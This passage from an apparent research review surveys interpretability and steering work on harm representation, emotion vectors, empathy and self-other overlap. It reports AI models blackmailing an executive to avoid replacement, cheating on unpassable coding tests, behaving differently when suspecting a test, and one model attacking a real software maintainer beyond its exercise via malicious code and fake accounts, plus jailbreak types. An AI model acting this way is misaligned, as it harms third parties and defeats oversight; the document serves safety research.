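Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, study an effect they call harm pressure. They wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. For example, a user might announce a plan to poison a relative and then ask which of two mushrooms is deadly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered every question correctly without the harmful statement. When the statement came first, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

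Even with the harmful statement, Haiku mostly still represented the right answer as true. Its features that respond to correct options became weaker overall under harm pressure, but in 93% of cases they were still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one.

Harm pressure interferes with the attention heads that pick out the answer. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, these heads find the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, they often attended to the wrong option. If the model had picked the right answer and a later step had flipped it, they would still have attended mostly to the correct option.

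If we describe a head's query and key as sums of features, the score it gives an earlier token is approximately a sum over pairs:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ *k*ⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ

Here *q*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* at the current token, *k*ⱼ is the activity of feature *j* at the earlier token, and *M*ᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. A positive *M*ᵢⱼ increases attention to the earlier token, and a negative one decreases it.

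Normally the query contains a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer, which combines positively with a "correct answer" feature in the correct option's key and increases attention to that option. A harmful purpose adds a competing feature to the query, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect". This feature usually activates when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers something else. It combines negatively with harm-detecting features in the key, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The two options then receive similar attention, and the wrong one often receives slightly more. "Refuse and redirect" hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads attend less to the correct answer as a side effect of attending less to signs of harm.

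Steering supported this explanation:

| Change made under harm pressure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| Weaken "refuse and redirect" | 93% |
| Weaken harm detection on the correct option | No consistent recovery |
| Strengthen harm detection on the incorrect option | 81% |

Strengthening harm detection on the incorrect option works because the heads then shift away from that option too, and the correct one comes out ahead by comparison. Weakening harm detection on the correct option doesn't work as well, and the reason is less obvious. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may add up signs of harm from several features across many layers, so weakening one feature leaves the others in place. Refusal, by contrast, seems to depend on a single feature that they could block at one layer. They leave the question open, partly because their features don't capture everything in the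 hidden states. If their explanation is right, making a harm more salient to a model would be easier than stopping the model from detecting one.

The base model, which had no assistant training yet, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement. Since Llorente-Saguer found that small models already represent harmfulness at that stage, the later training may mostly make that representation affect what the model does. Goel and colleagues don't know whether assistant training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

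Harm pressure is the clearest case of a represented harm changing what a model attends to, but it moves attention away from the harm. That can be a problem when the harm is somebody's suffering. Goel and colleagues found a similar interaction between "refuse and redirect" and a feature for users who list medical symptoms. By default, the model attends less to the symptoms and typically recommends a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. If the debt assistant treated "I've stopped eating" as a symptom, it might offer a helpline number but make little use of what the borrower had written.

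### Desperation, calm and blackmail

A model's response to a harm also depends on what else is active in its hidden states. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences it. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards. The vector for emotion *e* is

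*v*ₑ = (average for stories about *e*) − (average across all emotions)

They also removed from each vector the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies, to make it less sensitive to things unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great and that a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain, then asks for help getting more. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. This is encouraging for the debt case, where the tone is calm and the danger is also in the facts.

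The vectors also influence choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is close to the Buddhist idea of hedonic tone, because a pleasant or unpleasant quality attached to an option changes how likely the model is to pick it.

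The team then tested the vectors in a scenario where the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The released model rarely does this. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the snapshot towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0%. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common.

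Cheating followed the same pattern. In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the "desperate" vector grew more active with each failed attempt and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports that steering towards desperation raised the cheating rate from roughly 5% to roughly 70%. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

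Steering with "desperate" gives the model no new facts about the executive or about what blackmail would do to him. The model probably still represents the harm and gives it less weight, although the experiment didn't measure this. An engineer might therefore improve a model's conduct by weakening whatever competes with the harm for influence, such as desperation, without changing how the model represents the harm.

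Strengthening an emotion vector could also have unintended effects, because the same vector represents both other people's emotions and the assistant's own. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active on emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and later while the assistant weighed its own options. It also becomes active when a user has lost their job and received an eviction notice. An engineer who amplified it to make a borrower's plight more salient might end up with an assistant that acts desperately itself, perhaps by promising to cancel a debt without the authority to do so.

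Kinder emotions can cause problems too. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model sycophantic, so it agreed with users when it shouldn't have. A debt assistant with these emotions activated might tell the borrower that skipping meals until Friday is a sensible plan.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these vectors work like emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation, and these effects last for a while. They argue that the vectors influence a model's output only as any other feature of the context does, without reorganising the model's attention. Harm pressure is a partial counterexample, because a refusal feature there did change what the attention heads read. But that was a different kind of feature in a different model, and it affected a single answer.

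Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, rather than a lasting mood. A representation of the borrower's danger might therefore be strong at the remark about food and weak by the time the assistant writes about Friday. Attention heads can still retrieve information from the remark, but they have to do so at the point where the danger should affect the reply.

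### Facts that failed to stop an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the tests ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

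During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary so that the model can continue. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. In some runs, the model continued its task with simulated tools so that it could not harm anyone. In others, the team asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

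With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 statements, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25. For this model, an explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the victim, which supports the Buddhist advice that beginners should keep to precepts.

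Haiku's answers got worse when the user stated a harmful purpose, but a real victim didn't slow Mythos 5 down. One difference is where the harm came from. In the harm-pressure questions it came from the user, and assistant training gives models a lot of practice with harmful users. AISI had given Mythos 5 a legitimate task, and the harm came from a method the model found itself. The agents that booked the spa session for a pregnant client were in a similar position.

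Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When considering whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted by the designers because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

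The team calls this motivated reasoning, and suspects that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish a task. They concede that the evidence for this cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. This resembles attraction in the Buddhist account, with the task in place of the self. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer in whatever way would make the attack acceptable.

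This evidence comes from actions, answers and written reasoning, so it doesn't establish what the hidden states represented. The model may have represented the harm only weakly while it worked, and strongly once a question brought it up, in which case making the harm more salient during the task might have stopped the attack. Or it may have represented the harm strongly throughout but given the task more weight, in which case a stronger representation might only have produced more elaborate excuses. Running a probe for harm to others on the hidden states just before the attack, and again when the team asked its question, could help distinguish these possibilities.

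Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. This result depends partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked, but it more often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

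A model can also behave well for reasons that have little to do with harm. In a further evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. In their reasoning when they held back, Opus 5 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. A test that counted only attacks would rank GPT-5.5 slightly above Opus 5, although GPT-5.5 might well attack without those obstacles.

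### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If models can represent a harm without acting on it, developers could try to train the connection between representation and action directly. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) does this for harmful requests. The paper first examines jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active, some did the reverse, and some that disguised the request as a programming task weakened both.

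The team also looked at the hidden states while the model wrote its answer. With two of the three kinds of jailbreak, the representations of harm and refusal both became strong again as the harmful text appeared, but the model had already started answering and it continued. The researchers therefore compute each direction twice, once from the request and once from the first 32 tokens of the answer, and train the model at both places.

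For a harmful request, the loss is

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*ref)

where *p*harm and *p*ref measure how closely the hidden states align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is a target. Suppose *m* is 0.5. A jailbreak with *p*harm at 0.6 and *p*ref at 0.1 gives a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal, and training raises *p*ref until the loss disappears. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of either measure. Two more terms reward the model for writing refusals to harmful requests and for answering harmless ones much as it did before.

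The formula pushes up both harmfulness and refusal on the same requests, but a model could satisfy it by computing the two separately, so it doesn't make refusal depend on harm. The two directions became more alike in the layers the team trained, as one would expect if they had become linked. A stricter test would weaken the harmfulness direction after training and check whether the model refuses less.

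As a defence, the method works well. The results for Llama 3.1 8B compare it with ordinary training on the same examples and with RepBend, another method that trains hidden states:

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Trained only to write refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |

RepBend stopped slightly more jailbreaks but made the model nearly useless, while HARC left the model's scores on general ability tests almost unchanged. HARC was weak against requests disguised as programming tasks, which still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 35% before training. The model hardly represented these requests as harmful to begin with, and the team explains that the method can only strengthen a signal that already exists. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also undo the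 training with about 160 harmful examples.

HARC trains a model to refuse when it registers harm, but the debt assistant needs to respond to harm by helping. The lender's request for a letter is harmless, so this training would teach the assistant to write it as usual. It could also make the assistant slightly less sensitive to the borrower, because the harmless examples come from ordinary conversations, some of which may mention illness or grief. If the harmfulness direction responds to such remarks, the loss trains that response away.

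A developer could use the same method to couple different directions, replacing the harmfulness direction with one for another person's distress and the refusal direction with one for helpful replies. The second replacement would be harder. Refusals are similar enough that *HARC* can use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as a training target, but helpful replies vary with the person's needs. One borrower needs groceries, another needs a later payment date and a third needs a doctor. A direction averaged over these replies might capture little beyond their sympathetic tone, and the assistant could then learn to write a kind letter that still demands payment on Friday.

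## Can steering a model's activations make it care?

Steering is a quicker way than training to test whether strengthening a representation changes what a model does. Steering with emotion vectors made Claude more likely to blackmail an executive, and Bombaerts and colleagues propose steering with loving attention vectors. Other researchers have built vectors for empathy and altruism in much the same way as the honesty vector. They average a model's hidden states at one layer over each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as warm and cold replies to people asking for support, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector *v*. Then, while the model writes, they add a multiple of *v* to the hidden state *h* at that layer: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

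Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take *h* = (1, 2), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2:

*h*′ = (1 + 2 × 0.6, 2 + 2 × 0.8) = (2.2, 3.6)

We read the property off a hidden state by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in *v* and adding the results. Before steering, the reading along *v* is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. After steering, it is 2.2 × 0.6 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 4.2. It rises by exactly α because *v* has length 1. Steering doesn't change the reading along any direction at right angles to *v*. For example, the reading along (0.8, −0.6) is −0.4 both before and after.

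Adding a fixed amount to a model's activations doesn't quite make suffering more salient. Suppose the borrower's email scores 4 along a distress direction and a routine email about a late payment scores 1. Adding 2 to both gives 6 and 3, so the gap is still 3. Doubling both would give 8 and 2, widening the gap to 6 and making the borrower's email stand out more. The empathy studies add a fixed amount, which is closer to a general push towards caring language than to greater sensitivity to distress. Later layers can still respond to the same push differently in different conversations.

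### Warmer wording

Two of the studies score replies with EPITOME, a scheme for rating empathy in online peer support. It gives a reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing warmth or concern, showing understanding of the person's situation, and asking about it. A classifier trained on human ratings assigns the scores.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, built a vector for each of the three kinds of empathy from 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring replies. They steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at layer 15, and at a steering strength of α = 1 every vector raised its target score. The vectors also interfered with one another. In Llama 3.1, the vector for asking questions raised that score by 0.57 but lowered warmth by 0.225. A developer who wanted a more empathetic assistant would therefore have to decide which kind of empathy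 to prioritize.

Ha and colleagues also tried simply telling the models "Respond empathetically to the seeker". The table gives the change in the warmth score.

| Model | Instruction | Steering, α = 1 | Steering, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.32 | +0.12 | +0.16 |

The two experiments formatted the input differently, so the comparison is inexact, but one sentence in the prompt had a larger effect than moderate steering in every model. Prompts telling a model to be an empathetic or a cynical person also changed its warmth, but only about 3% of the change they made to the hidden states lay along the three empathy vectors. The vectors evidently don't capture most of what happens inside a model when a prompt changes its manner.

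Ha and colleagues scored these replies with the classifier and a second language model, without human raters, and the scores can be generous. When someone wrote about how nice it was to lie on the grass, the steered Mistral agreed that nature is calming, and its score for understanding rose from 0 to 2. They also left out posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the results don't cover some of the people in most danger.

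Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used stricter controls. In Qwen2.5 7B, strong steering along a warmth direction raised the warmth score by 0.29. That is about 26% of the difference between the model's ordinary replies to emotional prompts and to neutral ones, which was 1.10. The corresponding figures were 8% in Llama 3.1 and 4% in Gemma 2. Steering Qwen along twelve random directions of the same length at the same layer barely changed its score, so the effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the model. The effect appeared in replies to emotional prompts and hardly at all in replies to neutral ones, which is some evidence that a fixed steering vector can act selectively.

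Steering along a second direction, for understanding, had no measurable effect. Jisun doesn't conclude that the steering failed, because the classifier may not be able to detect greater understanding. On 16 pairs of equally warm replies, it couldn't reliably identify which reply showed more understanding. Six volunteers also compared replies, but on test pairs with a known answer they were right 23 times out of 42, which is close to guessing. Their judgments of the steered replies therefore couldn't show whether people notice the added warmth.

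Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, obtained more useful human ratings. To find where steering would matter most, they estimated how much each part of Llama 3.1 8B affects its choice between two continuations. In one prompt, someone mentions floods that destroyed entire villages and the other person begins "That's", which could continue with "devastating" or "fine". They settled on layers 2 and 3 and the last 15 tokens, and added the vector only there. Three annotators then rated replies in everyday text-message conversations from 1 to 5.

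| Condition, single reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Steering at the chosen place | 3.53 |
| Steering at every layer and token | 2.76 |
| No steering | 2.54 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.20 |

Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that location is the main problem in steering. But adding a vector at all 32 layers is a far larger intervention than adding it at one, so the second row may only show the effect of steering too strongly. Each average is also based on only 10 to 46 ratings.

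The largest effects appeared in conversations of several turns, where the share of positive replies rose from 33% to about 78%. Steering probably didn't cause this rise, because the share rose by about as much in conversations with no steering on either turn.

The steered model's warmth was sometimes out of place. When somebody mentioned going sledding with roommates, the model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Chebrolu and colleagues explain that a fixed vector encodes a direction of behaviour but not whether it suits the conversation.

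### Help that costs something

All three studies measured wording. The debt assistant could score well on all their measures by writing a sympathetic letter that still demands payment on Friday. A test of care in a stronger sense has to make helping conflict with something else the model is supposed to achieve.

Cadile (2025) tried this in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, which defines empathy in action as a willingness to meet a need even at the expense of an assigned goal. In one scenario, the model is collecting coins and sees somebody being harassed. With the empathy direction subtracted from its activations, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that it noted the harassment but that the task was its priority. With the direction added, it wrote that it would step in.

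Probes detected this kind of empathy almost perfectly in three small models, with AUROCs between 0.996 and 1.00, where 1 means that every empathetic text scores higher than every unempathetic one and 0.5 is guessing. Steering was less reliable, succeeding in 61.7% of cases in Phi-3-mini and 65.3% in Qwen. In Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training, it succeeded in 94.4% of cases when Cadile added empathy, but subtracting empathy produced empty replies and strings of repeated words.

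Cadile's controls were weak. Each condition had only five replies, and Cadile judged their coherence with simple checks such as counting keywords. Cadile compared the probe with random directions but reports no such comparison for steering. The probe's test also seems to have been easy, since about one in twenty random directions reached an AUROC of 0.857 or more.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The probe's readings on a set of scored replies were all negative, and Cadile suggests that the probe may measure "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy. The two look alike in these scenarios because the only alternative to pursuing coins is helping. But the debt assistant could stop focusing on the repayment schedule and still ignore the borrower's hunger.

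Cadile scored what the models wrote about a scenario, so a model's promise to intervene required no sacrifice. Economic games come closer to measuring sacrifice because the model has to state an amount of money. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as giving to charity and helping coworkers. Qwen2.5 7B gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. This is the clearest sign in these studies that steering can change a model's decisions as well as its wording. However, the model also gave more when steered strongly away from altruism than when steered mildly away from it. Part of the increase could therefore come from disrupting the model's activations in any direction, and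 steering with random vectors of the same size would help test this.

Sun and Zhang also found that steering can change a model's words more than its decisions. In a game where the model has cost another player $100 and chooses how much to pay back, strong altruism steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only half. In a game about trusting someone who had previously broken a promise to cooperate, steering with a forgiveness vector made the answers sound more forgiving, yet the model sent less money. It explained that small amounts would rebuild confidence carefully, so an evaluator who read only the explanations would have thought the steering had worked.

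Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, investigated which representations affect how much money a model gives away. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to be generous or selfish in the dictator game and picked out the 2,048 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two prompts. Some of these features made words about strategy more likely, such as "split", "equal" and "zero". Others made emotional words more likely, such as "sad", "hate" and "fun". Changing the strategy features altered how much the model gave, but changing the emotional features had little effect. If the same holds for the debt assistant, an engineer could make its letters more emotional without changing the payment they demand.

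Their controls are better than those in most of this work. Features that were more active in step-by-step reasoning tasks changed giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of features chosen at random from the list. A vector built from the dictator game also worked in other games. In one, where the model decided how much to invest with a partner who might not repay it, steering raised the investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of its money. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it doesn't just make numbers bigger.

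None of this shows that the models responded to anyone's need. The other player is anonymous and isn't suffering, and the money is imaginary. A model steered towards an even split may be fairer without being more attentive to distress. In the debt case, the assistant would also be generous with the lender's money, and a fixed push towards generosity could reduce the payment for a rich borrower just as easily as for a hungry one. A better experiment would steer an agent in a task like the spa booking, where helping the client means doing less than the user asked. It would also include clients who can safely use the hot tub.

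### Why a property can be easy to read and hard to change

The two-number example can show how a perfect probe might give no control. Suppose the later layers choose between two letters by reading the hidden state along *u* = (0.8, −0.6). Steering by α*v* changes that reading by

α(*u*·*v*) = 2 × (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0

The distress reading along *v* nearly doubles, from 2.2 to 4.2, but the assistant writes the same letter. A probe along *v* could still detect distress perfectly if the readings along *u* and *v* usually rise and fall together in ordinary text. Steering along *v* works only if a later part of the model uses *v* itself. This is only a first approximation, because later layers do more than take one reading.

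In work from May 2026, Goel and colleagues found real cases of this. When they asked a Claude model what colour grass is, two of its features for green became active. The two looked almost the same by the usual methods of interpretation, but suppressing the first changed nothing, while suppressing the second changed the answer from green to red. This was because they affect different later features. The first mostly affects features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green. The second affects features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green".

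They found a similar pair of features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. One led to later features for describing a willingness to act, and the other led to features for acting on it. In a blackmail scenario, strengthening the second feature made the model blackmail someone, but strengthening the first didn't. Empathy features may well divide in the same way. A feature that activates on the borrower's remark might lead to features for describing hunger, expressing sympathy or changing the payment plan, and only those for changing the plan would help the borrower much on Friday.

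Engineers could therefore choose features by what they affect, though this is still unreliable. Goel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the answer to a prompt. They scored the rank of the correct feature from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would give about 0.5. The score was 0.446 with the usual descriptions and improved to 0.355 when they added information about later features.

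Removing a direction can also reveal effects that adding it doesn't. In Gemma 2, adding Jisun's direction for understanding had no measurable effect, but removing it from every layer lowered the classifier's score for understanding from 0.31 to 0.11. Shorter replies explained only part of this drop. A model may need a representation to show understanding, even if strengthening that representation doesn't make it show more.

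### Steering during training

A steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it to the model's activations, but developers can also use vectors during training to change what a model learns. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (presenting made-up statements as facts). To build one for evil, they have a model answer questions, first with prompts telling it to be evil and then with prompts telling it not to be, and subtract the second set's average hidden state from the first's.

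Chen and colleagues mainly use these vectors for what they call preventative steering. A developer may have to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on a particular set of examples, when some of the examples are bad. To keep the model from becoming evil, the developer counterintuitively adds the evil vector during training and removes it afterwards.

An invented example shows how it can work. Suppose the model predicts the bad examples best when its reading along the evil vector is 5, but the reading starts at 1. Ordinary training pushes the reading up to 5. If the developer adds 6, the reading starts at 7, and training pushes it down by 2, to 5. When the developer then removes the 6, the reading falls to −1, and the model is less evil than when it started.

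Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this reversal in several models. Adding the vector made training push hidden states away from evil instead of further towards it. Preventative steering reduced Qwen2.5 7B's evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100 on severe examples, and from 34.3 to 1.3 on milder ones. With a random vector of the same length, 98% of the evil remained on the severe examples, so the content of the vector matters. The defence still worked, though less well, when Grant and colleagues removed the reversal, so the reversal is only part of the explanation.

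Preventative steering also blocks harmless learning. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Steering cut the share of text the model wrote in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering stopped nearly all of the evil and the capitals.

Therefore, if the developer of the debt assistant added a care vector while training on kind letters, and then removed the vector, the assistant would probably learn less kindness than it would from the letters alone. Grant and colleagues found this kind of suppression when the trait was optimism, which many developers would like to keep. Subtracting the care vector during training might instead make the weights supply more care, but none of these studies tried it. *VSPO* (2026) takes another approach, using steering to vary a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning so that the desired change lasts.

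Preventative steering preserves knowledge better than steering at run time. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Andy Arditi taught 1,000 new facts to Qwen2.5 7B, which raised its accuracy on them to 93% but made it hallucinate more. Steering at run time brought hallucination back to its earlier level but cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

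Knowledge tests can miss other changes. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used the method against hallucination in three models. In Qwen2.5 7B, it changed refusals far more than hallucination. The hallucination score fell from more than 96% to 77.3%, while the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Tang and colleagues think much of this second drop may come from undoing damage from the training data, which seemed to weaken refusals by itself. In a model twice the size, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one safety test and lowered it slightly on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

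Another way to protect a model is to remove the unwanted representation during training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that learn to give bad advice on one subject and then behave badly on many others. Before any such training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and found a few directions that separated the two readings. Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout training reduced bad answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, which would be a drawback if the training were meant to teach something useful, such as how to negotiate a repayment plan.

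### What else changes

Steering can make a model less competent. One measure of this is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. When Ha and colleagues steered Llama towards warmth, its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.04 to 8.29 with α = 1, and to 9.37 with α = 2. When Chebrolu and colleagues increased α from 2.0 to 2.5, replies became only slightly more emotional, but perplexity rose by 64%. At extreme strengths, Sun and Zhang's model sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its stated reasons stopped matching its choices. An assistant in that state might send the borrower a very tender message with the wrong repayment dates.

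Milder steering changes other traits too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three open models and had another model score every reply for 67 behaviours. Each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The most common pattern, a shift between long, elaborate answers and short ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Researchers who build an empathy vector should therefore check whether it mostly makes replies longer.

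A developer can't rule out side effects by comparing steering vectors. Steering one Gemma model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between the two vectors can predict both results, because the similarity is the same whichever vector is used for steering. The best measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A care vector could be at right angles to the refusal direction and still make the assistant easier to persuade to do something harmful.

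Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector's effect would spread through the later layers of the unsteered model. For side effects flagged as large, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Before using a care vector, the lender would still need to test whether the assistant keeps other customers' details private, admits what it doesn't know and adds up the instalments correctly.

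## Does making a model treat itself and others alike make it honest?

Unlike run-time steering, self-other overlap (SOO) fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It aims to narrow the gap between how a model represents itself and how it represents others, which is close to the fault that Buddhists find in ordinary perception. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) defines SOO as the extent to which a model has similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. The team, which works at the technology company AE Studio, hoped that more overlap would lead to less lying.

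### Matching "yourself" and "Bob"

The training data are pairs of unfinished prompts. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room "to yourself". In the other, Bob plans to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room "to Bob". Neither prompt describes what is in any room or includes an answer, so the training data contain no examples of honest replies.

For each pair, the training goes as follows:

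1. Run the model on the "yourself" prompt and record the output of the attention heads at one chosen layer, *A*self.
2. Run it on the "Bob" prompt and record the same thing, *A*other.
3. Compute the loss, which is the mean squared difference between the two lists of numbers.
4. Adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls.

With *n* numbers in each list, the loss is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*A*self,ᵢ − *A*other,ᵢ)²

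Suppose each list has only two numbers, (1.0, 0.2) for "yourself" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Bob". Then

*L* = [(1.0 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.8)²] / 2 = (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26

If training moves each list a quarter of the way towards the other, they become (0.9, 0.35) and (0.7, 0.65), and the loss falls to 0.065.

The loss is symmetric, so it would reach zero whether the model came to represent Bob as it now represents itself, or itself as it now represents Bob. A model that usually lies to Bob could therefore satisfy this objective by misleading itself. Carauleanu and colleagues mention self-deception as a possible problem and expect that believing false statements would hurt a model's performance. That may be so, but the loss they used for language models has no term for performance, so this training would not penalize self-deception.

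The researchers trained small adapters in three open models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B and CalmeRys 78B. Fifteen training runs, five for each model, took about 65 minutes in total on a single graphics processor.

### From empathy in brains to honesty in models

The idea comes from neuroscience. Carauleanu and colleagues cite two theories that people empathize with others because their brains represent themselves and others in partly the same way. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more of this overlap than usual in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less of it when they respond to pain, and they are more likely to deceive and manipulate. Another study found that altruists lie less when the lie would hurt someone.

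These findings come from different studies of different people, and none of them shows that increasing overlap makes people more honest. The overlap in the brain studies concerned pain and distress, while the training prompts are about which room to recommend to a thief. If altruists lie less when a lie would do harm, their honesty may depend on concern for the person they are talking to, so overlap without that concern might not have the same effect.

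In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the link in the opposite direction by fine-tuning language models on psychopathic and other antisocial traits. The models told more deceptive lies, which fits the idea that callousness and dishonesty go together in models as they do in people. But psychologists include manipulation in these traits, so the training may have taught the models to deceive more or less directly.

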